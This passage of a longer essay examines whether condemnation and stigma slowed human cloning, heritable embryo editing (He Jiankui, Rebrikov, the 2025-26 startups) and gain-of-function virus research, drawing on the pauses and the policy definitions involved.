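But in 2020 Greely doubted that the public had absorbed this point, and noted that some bereaved parents might still want a lost child back and that there were more self-absorbed billionaires than ever. One South Korean scientist was charging $100,000 to clone a pet in 2016, so some people will pay a lot for a copy that won't have the original's memories. Low demand explains why no cloning industry exists, but one determined customer could be enough to produce one clone. Having to find many egg donors and surrogates, accept repeated miscarriages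 and face public disgust also reduces demand, so stigma may be partly responsible for the lack of customers.

The later lack of human cloning fits best with scientists having found a substitute for cloned embryos. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 he and others did the same with human cells. Scientists no longer needed cloned embryos to make cells that matched a patient. Reprogrammed cells don't help anyone who wants a cloned baby, but they removed the main respectable reason for learning to clone human embryos, so the skill stayed rare.

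From 2012, the gene-editing tool CRISPR offered ambitious scientists a more exciting goal than cloning. Greely asks why anyone would settle for a copy of a person when they could try to make an improved one. NPR (2025) reports that startups now openly pursue edited embryos. Dattaro (2026), in *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a 'gateway' to ethically questionable uses*, reports that American scientists have edited human embryos with a more precise technique.

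Even Bryan Johnson, a wealthy longevity enthusiast who looks like Greely's ideal customer, chose a substitute for cloning. In July 2026 he announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, explains that he had only had some of his own cells reprogrammed into stem cells. He used the disreputable word for a respectable procedure, the opposite of relabelling, and evidently expected it to bring him attention.

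### Plans that stayed private

Greely could count only public announcements, and at least one person was making plans in private. In July 2018 the American programmer Bryan Bishop approached the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, seeking several million dollars for a venture to create a genetically modified baby and possibly a human clone within five years. SEE Check's *Epstein Emails Do Not "Prove" Russian Propaganda About Secret Biolabs in Ukraine* reports that Bishop expected investors in such a project to want anonymity.

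*Bryan Bishop*, a page on Epstein Exposed, a website that indexes the released files, quotes Epstein's reply that he had no objection to investing: "The problem is only if I am seen to lead." Bishop says he never took money from Epstein. If the quotation is accurate, Epstein was worried about being seen with the project but was not put off by disgust. He had already lost his reputation, so his case is weak evidence about ordinary investors.

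A case from 2026 is harder to interpret. In March the California startup R3 Bio said it hoped to grow sets of organs without a brain, as a substitute for laboratory animals and eventually as a source of human organs (Mullin, 2026, *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing*). A week later *MIT Technology Review* reported that R3 Bio's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" as spare bodies for people.

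The company denied this, calling any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", though a cofounder reserved the right to discuss "hypothetical futuristic" ideas (Tangermann, *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*). The company later said on its website that it worked with microscopic structures in cell culture, not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) mocks the website statement for never saying whether the coverage was accurate, though the company had already given the magazine its denial.

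If the magazine is right, R3 Bio kept a disreputable plan private and gave the public a milder one. But making a body without a brain is a different goal from cloning a child, and respectable scientists discuss it openly. *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) considers making such bodies from stem cells, without any capacity for consciousness, and says that the ethical concerns are substantial. José Cibelli, who was among the first to try to clone human embryos, told *MIT Technology Review* that R3's alleged plan faced "so many barriers", including the law, safety and the lack of an artificial womb. Without an artificial womb, he said, someone would have to persuade a woman to carry an abnormal fetus.

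### Skilled teams and fringe groups

The people who could have cloned a child and the people who tried to were almost entirely different people, and stigma affected them differently.

Skilled teams stayed away from cloning a person. Mitalipov's laboratory cloned human embryos but did not try to start a pregnancy. Most of the scientists who spoke to *Scientific American* in 2016 knew of no one even considering it. Sandberg argues that bans affect research more than they affect the use of a finished technology, because researchers usually work openly in organizations that obey the law and depend on the rest of society for money and prestige. These conditions would also make researchers sensitive to disgrace.

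It is harder to say how much of their restraint came from fear of disgrace. Wilmut vehemently opposed cloning a person, citing the suffering of the child, and might have refused even if every colleague had approved. Scientists like him also helped create the stigma, so their convictions can't be cleanly separated from the pressure on younger colleagues.

Fringe groups ignored the stigma but lacked the skill to clone a human. Clonaid had no reputation among biologists to lose, but it also lacked what Mitalipov needed for his work, including thousands of eggs, years of practice in monkeys and colleagues who could check his results. Karpf similarly argues that breakthroughs need laboratories, equipment and a research community, which a lone rule-breaker doesn't have. Stigma may have made it harder for fringe groups to hire competent people, although the difficulty of the technique might have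 been enough to stop them.

So stigma only had to deter a few groups, and it delays a first attempt longest when few groups could make one. If ordinary fertility clinics could clone a person, the restraint of a few leading scientists would no longer be much protection, because there are far more fertility clinics than laboratories that can clone a monkey. Companies already clone dogs, horses and cattle for paying customers, so the general skill is spreading. In 2010 Lanza predicted that if anyone cloned a human, it would probably be "some wealthy eccentric individual" in a place with looser rules. Nobody is known to have done it yet.

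### Did the stigma slow cloning for stem cells?

Scientists start by cloning a human embryo whether they want stem cells or a baby, so disapproval of cloned babies could have held back medical research too. Diplomacy did link the two issues. The UN declaration was worded broadly enough to cover cloning embryos for research, and several countries that wanted such research voted against the declaration.

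The main American funding limit, however, predates the news of Dolly. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, first passed in 1996, bars federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. It would have restricted this work even if nobody had objected to cloned babies.

Scientists tried to protect research on cloned human embryos by condemning the cloning of babies. The Scientist's *Spotlight on Cloning* reports that Wilmut opposed cloning children but publicly called for cloning human embryos, which the Roslin Institute had a British licence to do. The licence shows that a government could allow embryo cloning while banning the cloning of children.

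Even where the work was allowed, embryos died at the same early stage in country after country until 2013, when Mitalipov's team found the right conditions. George Daley of Harvard Medical School told The Scientist, for *New Way to Make Embryonic Stem Cells*, that the advance proved nuclear transfer could work in human cells. More money and more laboratories might have produced that proof sooner. Hwang's fraud probably delayed the work too, since for almost two years the problem seemed to be solved already.

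By 2013 most of the field had moved to reprogrammed cells. Wilmut himself dropped his plans to clone human embryos in 2007 because he thought Yamanaka's method was more promising. According to Greely, that method is preferable because it is far simpler, needs no eggs or embryos, and raises no ethical or political concerns. So disapproval probably sped up the move, but scientists would have had good reason to make it anyway. Furman's and Vakili's counts of papers can't show how much disapproval mattered, because they cover all embryonic stem cell research and don't separate out work on cloned embryos.

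The work never stopped completely. In January 2026 the South Korean company Clonell Therapeutics launched a treatment platform that uses stem cells from cloned embryos, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Korea's Clonell launches Ultimate Regenerative Medicine Platform* (2026). The company advertises cells that match the patient, which Hwang had also claimed to offer.

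## Did condemning He Jiankui stop heritable gene editing?

Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but in November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him.

Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Scientists can also edit a human embryo in a dish, study it for a few days and let it die, so nobody inherits the change. In the eight years since He Jiankui's announcement, no one else is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, while laboratories in China, Russia, Britain and the United States have continued editing embryos for research.

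### The norm before 2018

Before 2018 most scientists in the field thought it was too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but few official bodies said it should never be done. China's health ministry had banned it in 2003 but set no penalties, according to Scientific American's *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies*. In early 2017, after CRISPR had made the idea practical, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. The committee left enforcement to governments and scientists' voluntary self-regulation.

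He Jiankui knew what his colleagues expected. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) describes a small meeting in California in January 2017 where He told leading scientists that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he asked a hospital in Shenzhen for ethics approval to do it.

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, thinks the 2017 committee shares the blame because it didn't draw a clear enough line. Richard Hynes, who helped write its report, replies that He Jiankui ignored the committee's strict criteria. Alta Charo, another member, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. When she asked him about the criteria, he said he had met all of them. His answer gives Hurlbut's view some support, since nobody can claim to have met the conditions of a flat prohibition. But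 the Chinese ban was a flat prohibition, at least on paper, and he broke that too.

### The people who knew

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the husband had HIV. Doctors can wash sperm to keep a father's virus out of the embryo, so the editing was meant to protect the children from infection later in life and spare them the discrimination their parents had faced. He used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. By his own account, only one of the twins born had the change in both copies of the gene, so the other would have no protection. A third edited child was born later.

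The first couples came to discuss consent for He Jiankui's study in June 2017, and the public did not hear about it for seventeen months. But his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on, including several distinguished scientists who disapproved.

Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, wrote to He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health and that Mello would rather not be kept informed. Mello didn't report the experiment and remained an adviser, according to *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019). Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report, spent more than half an hour telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. By then the team had transferred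 one edited embryo, without success. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, says he discouraged the experiment and urged him to get proper approval, but Quake called the pregnancy "quite an achievement" when he heard about it.

None of the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's work raised a public alarm. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that some of them said they had felt uneasy but had been unsure of his intentions. They also had no obvious authority to tell. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed creating an international one in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*. The scientists' disapproval stayed in private conversations and emails, where it had little effect on He Jiankui.

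Some of He Jiankui's secrecy seems to have come from fear of stigma. Ferrell says He kept the embryo work separate from his DNA-sequencing company because he thought a connection would harm the business. He may also have feared that regulators would stop him, or that a competitor would succeed first.

But he planned to reveal the experiment eventually. He had arranged for an Associated Press reporter to break the story when a journal published his paper. In his application for ethics approval, he compared the project to in vitro fertilization (IVF), whose development had won a Nobel Prize. The plan collapsed when a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found that He Jiankui had described the trial in a public Chinese registry. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, met him that morning and found him surprised by the criticism. He even asked her whether he should mention the babies in his talk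 at a gene-editing conference two days later.

He seems to have expected the disapproval to turn into praise once he could show healthy babies. If so, the prospect of stigma changed when he told the public but had little effect on what he did. The secrecy also meant that critics like Porteus reached him only after he had begun.

After the news broke, even having known about the experiment became a disgrace. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist and Benjamin's father, who had tried to dissuade He Jiankui, said that "everyone ran for the exits". Stanford investigated Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut and cleared them. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser, who had attended a consent meeting. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, notes a later report that Deem had regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this through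 his lawyers. Scientists now have more reason to report a similar plan if they hear of one, but also more reason to avoid hearing about it.

### Condemnation first, prison later

Within days, more than 100 Chinese scientists had signed a statement calling the research "crazy". The hospital whose ethics committee had supposedly approved the experiment said the signatures on the approval were probably forged. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded.

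In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and other specialists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on making genetically modified children. They also wanted an international framework to govern the technology (Genetic Literacy Project, *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). The organizers of the conference where He Jiankui spoke had declined to call for a ban. China tightened its rules on work with human embryos.

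At the end of 2019, thirteen months after his announcement, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. So for most of 2019, others with similar ambitions could see that he was disgraced but didn't know how severe his punishment would be.

One of them was John Zhang, who runs a fertility centre in New York. Zhang became known in 2016 for making a baby with DNA from three people, which he did in Mexico because American rules did not allow it. In 2018 he and He Jiankui discussed opening a clinic together in China and met officials in Hainan, a province that wanted to attract medical tourists. He Jiankui had also asked a consultant to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand, and several wanted to hear more. After the scandal, Zhang told Cohen that "of course" there would be no further collaboration.

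That is the most direct evidence that the scandal stopped planned work. Disapproval alone can't explain it, because investigators in Guangdong had announced by January 2019 that they would punish He Jiankui, and a partner facing prosecution could not help open a clinic.

### Denis Rebrikov asks for permission

The condemnation didn't deter Denis Rebrikov, the chief geneticist at Russia's largest state fertility clinic. In June 2019 he told *Nature* that he too intended to create gene-edited babies resistant to HIV.

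Rebrikov then changed his target to GJB2, a gene in which mutations cause a common form of hereditary deafness. *Technical Problems and Ethical Concerns Regarding Gene Editing*, a review of the field, attributes the change to pressure from scientists and public protests. Two deaf parents who each carry two faulty copies of the gene will pass the mutation to every embryo, so doctors can't select a healthy embryo instead of editing one. Pressure from other scientists may therefore have led him to a better medical argument for the same goal.

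Unlike He Jiankui, Rebrikov worked in the open. Cohen (2019), in *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene edited babies*, reports that Rebrikov planned to seek rigorous ethical and regulatory review. Russian law was unclear on whether the experiment was allowed, but he promised not to transfer an edited embryo to a woman's uterus without the health ministry's approval (N+1, *False start*). The World Health Organization (WHO) had called on all countries not to permit heritable editing, and in the autumn the ministry said that it agreed and that a permit would be premature. The WHO commended the ministry's position (RAPS, *WHO commends Russian response*).

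Rebrikov kept working on embryos in the laboratory but ran into technical trouble. In 2019 he said his method was about a month away from testing and that he had found a willing couple. *News of the "deaf project"* (Spasskaya, 2021) describes what his team reported in May 2021. CRISPR cut the gene reliably, but the embryos almost never used the DNA template the team supplied for the repair. In the first round, every embryo had also lost one copy of chromosome 13 or a large piece of it. A researcher on the team thought they needed about two more years, and Rebrikov said he no longer had anyone ready to have an edited child.

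These failures would have stopped a careful scientist, even one with a permit, so it is hard to tell how much the ministry's refusal mattered. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that, as of April 2026, the only known people edited as embryos were still the three children from He Jiankui's experiments.

The ministry could refuse Rebrikov's plans because he was open about them. Chinese officials had no such chance with He Jiankui, who worked in secret, unless they knew what he was doing. The Harvard geneticist George Church finds it inconceivable that they didn't. If condemnation leads the next person with such a plan to keep it secret, regulators will lose their best opportunity to refuse it.

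### Embryo editing in the laboratory

Editing embryos that nobody intends to implant is legal in at least eleven countries, including China, Britain and the United States, according to *Technical Problems and Ethical Concerns Regarding Gene Editing*. Nineteen others ban it.

Some Chinese scientists told Cohen that the scandal had affected their research. Nobody seems to have counted embryo-editing papers before and after 2018, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, so it isn't clear whether output fell, but the research continued. Chinese laboratories had been using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, on embryos since 2017. In 2023 a Chinese team published *Correction of the pathogenic mutation in the G6PC3 gene*, which describes an attempt to repair a disease-causing mutation in embryos.

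The disapproval may also have affected laboratory work in the United States. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). If so, a team in Oregon did not observe it, since it published work on edited embryos in 2017 and continued its research for years afterwards. The Dickey-Wicker amendment also denied such work federal money, which could explain a shortage of it without any agreement.

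In 2026 two academic groups published studies in *Nature* that used base editing on embryos. In June a team led by Kathy Niakan reported that human embryos without a working copy of the gene NANOG can't form the cells that later make the body. The University of Cambridge says the team worked under a licence from Britain's fertility regulator, used embryos, eggs and sperm donated by IVF patients, and let the embryos die within six and a half days.

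Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited embryos at sites linked to cholesterol and to fetal haemoglobin, posting its results in June and publishing them in September. The edited embryos had no large deletions, a clear improvement on ordinary CRISPR. But they survived only when the team delivered the editing tool as a protein, and most were mosaics, meaning that their cells didn't all carry the same DNA. *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (IOCB Prague, 2026), from the project's Czech partner, reports that the collaboration began in 2021, when He Jiankui was in prison.

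The Columbia team got funding for the work from the Czech institute, a New York foundation, a Korean fund and Genomic Prediction, a company that tests IVF embryos. Komor thinks the team may have broken the gentleman's agreement, and called the study "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli disagrees, pointing out that the method was toxic and that nobody could justify such a risk without a medical need.

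Better laboratory methods bring an edited baby closer, whatever their developers intend. Doudna has said that germline editing became inevitable when someone first used CRISPR on a human embryo, in 2015. But laboratory work has also produced some of the best arguments against editing embryos in the clinic. Niakan's earlier experiments showed that ordinary CRISPR damages chromosomes in embryos, and her team concluded that nobody should use it to correct an embryo's genes.

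### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

Commercial interest in edited babies had been growing before the scandal, but for years afterward it was no longer publicly visible. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos in the Oregon laboratory, said that in six years in the field he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take the work to the clinic. "But suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one," he said.

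| Company | What it proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio, California | Editing embryos to prevent disease, with intelligence also part of its pitch | Ran out of money and ceased operations in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | Editing embryos to end genetic disease | Stopped work at the end of 2025 after its founders fell out; one of them announced the closure in March 2026 |
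| Preventive, California | Research on whether embryo editing can safely prevent serious disease | Announced $30 million in funding in October 2025 and says it does only preclinical research |
| Origin Genomics, New York | Correcting disease genes in embryos | Launched in March 2026 by Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, and was testing its technology in cells in September |

None of them is known to have started a pregnancy. Several people in the field have considered other countries. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, though the company denies trying to make a baby, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. Bootstrap Bio had considered running gene-editing trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, but those trials would have been on adults. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotechnology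 company Nucleostream, suggested at a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley that someone could implant edited embryos in a foreign country.

The two closures aren't good evidence that stigma still works. Bootstrap Bio's chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED that he couldn't get enough investors interested despite promising laboratory results. Investors may have worried about their reputations, but they also had reason to be wary of an unproven technique and an American ban. Manhattan Genomics closed because its founders disagreed over a company of the same name that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands. Tie says she returned the investors' money, and she started again within months.

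### Why disapproval lost some of its force

Professional bodies were at least as hostile in 2025 as they had been in 2019. In May, three organizations that represent makers of cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year moratorium. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes denying academic and financial rewards to researchers who pursue unsanctioned heritable editing, and restricting their access to equipment and materials. In November, as the start-ups made news, the same groups went further. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) asks regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who works outside established ethical and legal limits.

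This is close to an explicit proposal to stigmatize the goal. The groups also have a business reason for it. Their members treat patients by editing the DNA of non-reproductive cells, so the changes aren't inherited, and they fear that a scandal over gene-edited babies would damage trust in those treatments. Scientists who wanted to clone embryos for stem cells had the same reason to condemn the cloning of babies.

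BioNews's *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. The call also relies on rewards that mean little to the people it targets. A professor needs grants, publications in good journals and the respect of colleagues, but a start-up founder with investors can manage without them. Preventive's backers, whose money and careers biologists don't control, include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with his husband, Oliver Mulherin.

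Disgrace can even bring useful publicity. Tie became widely known in 2025 through her relationship with He Jiankui, which has since ended. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, published in Biopolitical Times by a group that campaigns against heritable editing, says she ran his social media account for a while and posted jokes about his time in prison. *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (Stein, 2025) reports that He Jiankui went from repentant to defiant after his release and vowed to return to editing embryos.

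Privately funded companies need skilled people, so disapproval among scientists should still have an effect, but it hasn't kept them all away. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon, advises Preventive, though she wants to begin with rare cases of serious disease and thinks some of the people involved in these companies are naive about what could go wrong. One of the inventors of prime editing, another precise method, also advises Preventive. Mitalipov, whose team had cloned human embryos, publicly supported Manhattan Genomics. No scientist of that standing backed the companies that promised cloned babies.

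Better tools make it easier for such scientists to take part. Much of the case against He Jiankui was that the technique was dangerous, and that argument weakens as the technique improves. Base and prime editing avoid the double cut that makes embryos lose chromosomes. In 2023 American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, which improved gene editing's reputation. Some people also see He Jiankui's twins as evidence of safety because nobody has reported any problems with them, though nobody has published their medical records. Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired He Jiankui's session in 2018, says the technology isn't ready but is "definitely getting there".

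A stigma based on danger is therefore likely to be temporary. The groups that called for the moratorium in 2025 seem aware of this, since they also said that heritable editing is ethically indefensible and that ethical concerns would remain even after many years of safety studies in monkeys.

The companies also describe their goal more attractively than He Jiankui did. NPR quotes Tie saying that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions", and that the mission was to end genetic disease. She gives a different reason for the work but doesn't hide what she plans to do to embryos, so this isn't quite the relabelling done by researchers who removed sensitive words from their grant proposals.

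Polls suggest that public support for gene editing depends heavily on the reason for it. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that majorities in all 20 countries it surveyed favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Armstrong cited Pew's results when he announced that he wanted to invest in embryo editing.

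Disease prevention is a weaker argument for heritable editing than it sounds, because most couples at risk can already use IVF and choose an embryo without the faulty gene. Only couples who would pass the disease to every embryo need editing. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which Undark describes, estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. The numbers are larger elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India are in this position because of one blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. Even so, it's hard to see how American start-ups could sustain a business on these cases alone.

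Berry's conclusion, on a slide at the Berkeley meeting, was that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". About 100 people attended, including scientists, entrepreneurs and prospective parents. One of the organizers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, told Undark that he thinks AI is likely to destroy the world and that he hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it. He sees this as a reason to break the taboo on germline editing.

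### What still prevents a pregnancy

For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider any proposal for a clinical study involving edited embryos. In practice, this makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. Benjamin Hurlbut says the rider has "held a line", but it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratory work, and Congress has to renew it every year.

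Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to revise the rider. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around federal restrictions. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tie's new company was arguing that it may be time to reconsider the prohibition. A year earlier, NPR had noted that the Trump administration's support for IVF and dislike of regulation might make a change possible.

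Laws and licences also restrict heritable gene editing. Using edited embryos to start a pregnancy is illegal in Britain and many other countries. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base and prime editing, says its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline. A company that ignored this would risk losing the right to use tools it depends on. Universities and other nonprofit institutions can use the technologies for internal research without a written licence, so the restriction mainly affects companies.

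The main technical obstacle is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells differ genetically from one another. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those doesn't show that the rest are sound. Mikhalchenko thinks a well-funded company could solve the problem within a few years, at least for particular diseases.

Estimates of how long a first attempt will take depend partly on what people mean by ready. Berry thought someone with enough funding could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. Amato said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three organizations behind the moratorium call thought it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. Someone willing to expose a child to those risks could try sooner, which is how He Jiankui came to be first.

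## Did the pauses on gain-of-function research stop the work or move it?

Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, but virologists have never agreed about gain-of-function research. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism new abilities, though in the policy dispute it usually means experiments that could make a virus more transmissible or deadly. Supporters want to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic, so that health officials can prepare. Opponents fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could use the published results to do harm. Officials call research that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes dual-use research.

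Since 2012, scientists or the US government have halted some of this research three times.

| Halt | Who called it | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on bird flu transmission experiments | 39 influenza researchers | 60 days | A year, from January 2012 |
| Federal funding pause | The White House | 12 months | About 38 months, from October 2014 |
| Federal suspension | President Trump, by executive order | Until agencies put a new policy into practice | Began in May 2025 and continued into the autumn of 2026 |

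The pauses stopped particular projects. There is much less evidence that they sent the work abroad, and the dispute over the best-known example, American funding for a laboratory in Wuhan, is mostly about definitions.

### The researchers' own pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

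Gerald Epstein describes what followed in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had no power to block publication, to review the papers. The board first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously in favor of publishing a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other.

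By then the researchers had stopped. In January 2012 the lead scientists and their colleagues, 39 people in total, had announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They acknowledged an "intense public debate" but defended the work as safe and important. They extended the pause, and three leading flu researchers later called for its end, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others nearly had. In January 2013 all 39 and one new signatory declared it over.

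No law required this pause, so it is the clearest case in the field of scientists halting work because other people objected. But the signatories never accepted that their goal was disgraceful. They wanted time to agree on terms for continuing, and these soon followed. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, set seven conditions for funding such experiments on H5N1. Epstein considers the first the most important: the altered virus had to be one that could arise in nature. A virus that would never arise in nature threatens people only if it escapes from a laboratory, so studying it protects hardly anyone.

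According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, 56 scientists from more than a dozen countries asked the president of the European Commission in December 2013 for an analysis of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments. They disputed the claim that the experiments helped evaluate drugs, arguing that only clinical trials could do that. Fouchier and others replied that controls on publishing their data hindered academic freedom.

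### The American funding pause

In 2014, leading American government laboratories reported several accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that were supposed to be inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made people ask what a similar mistake with an enhanced virus would do.

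Scientists formed two opposing groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly measured its risks and benefits and compared it with safer experiments. Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both 2011 studies, said that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were too unpredictable for accurate risk-benefit analysis.

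On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The U.S. Government (2014) said in its published answers to researchers' questions that the NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Agencies stopped the contract work they were funding but asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

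The 18 projects belonged to at least 14 institutions. Shea (2014) concluded in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress, that any effect of the pause would be concentrated in a narrow field. He pointed out that the NIH institute for infectious diseases alone had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013.

The number of paused projects could also fall. The NIH asked project leaders to assess whether the pause applied to their work, then discussed individual experiments with them. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. When the government began reviewing frozen projects in 2018, only two were put forward. The other 16 could include projects that were exempted, that the NIH decided had never met the criteria, or whose leaders had changed or dropped the experiments. The drop from 18 to two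 therefore doesn't measure how much research the pause ended.

HHS reports that funds for paused work went to other research within the same awards. This redirection was unusually easy because the scientists kept their grants and presumably their staff. They also had reason to think they could return to the paused work. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the agency kept accepting applications for the kind of study it had stopped funding.

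The government had planned to finish its deliberations in 12 months, but it didn't get the advisory board's recommendations until May 2016 or adopt a review process for HHS until December 2017. Shea had warned that scientists might leave the field for lack of money, or that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions. Nobody seems to have checked either prediction by following people and papers across borders, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. With only 18 projects, such a comparison may not show much.

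### Four reviews in seven years

From December 2017, a committee above the NIH had to review any proposal likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". HHS could then fund the project, require changes or reject it. Over the next seven years the committee reviewed four proposals.

In 2018, HHS approved the two projects left over from the pause, with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. The NIH's infectious disease institute referred a third project for review in 2019 and a fourth in 2024. *Research Reviews*, a list kept by HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, shows that the institute removed the enhanced-pathogen work from the third project and funded no part of the fourth.

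Four reviews could mean that the framework discouraged scientists from proposing such work, that few had ever wanted to do it, or that most of the work escaped review. Epstein says the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. He compares it with a survey by Gillum and co-workers, in which 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who responded said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein thinks their answers probably represent tens of institutions.

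He argues that either these professionals misunderstood the definition or the policy was missing most of the research it was written for, and he finds neither explanation reassuring. If the policy was missing most of it, plenty of research took place during the seven years with hardly any reviews, and the number of reviews is a very poor measure of whether the work had stopped.

### What counted as gain-of-function

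Each new policy changed the definition of the research it covered, and usually the name as well.

| Year | Official term | What the policy covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gain-of-function, for H5N1 and later H7N9 bird flu | Making these viruses spread among mammals through the air |
| 2014 | Gain-of-function | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals |
| 2017 | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Enhancing a pathogen so that it is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, with exceptions for surveillance and vaccine production |
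| 2024 | Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Similar, but including pathogens that cause moderate disease, and without those exceptions |
| 2026 | Dangerous gain-of-function | Any of seven changes to any harmful biological agent, if the result could seriously harm society |

Under these definitions, the same experiment could be subject to a halt in one year and exempt in another. Under the 2017 exceptions, for example, a virus that a team made more transmissible while developing a vaccine did not count as an enhanced pathogen, however dangerous it was. The advisory board had recommended reviewing any study that produced such a virus, whatever the study's purpose, and in 2023 it asked the government to remove the exceptions.

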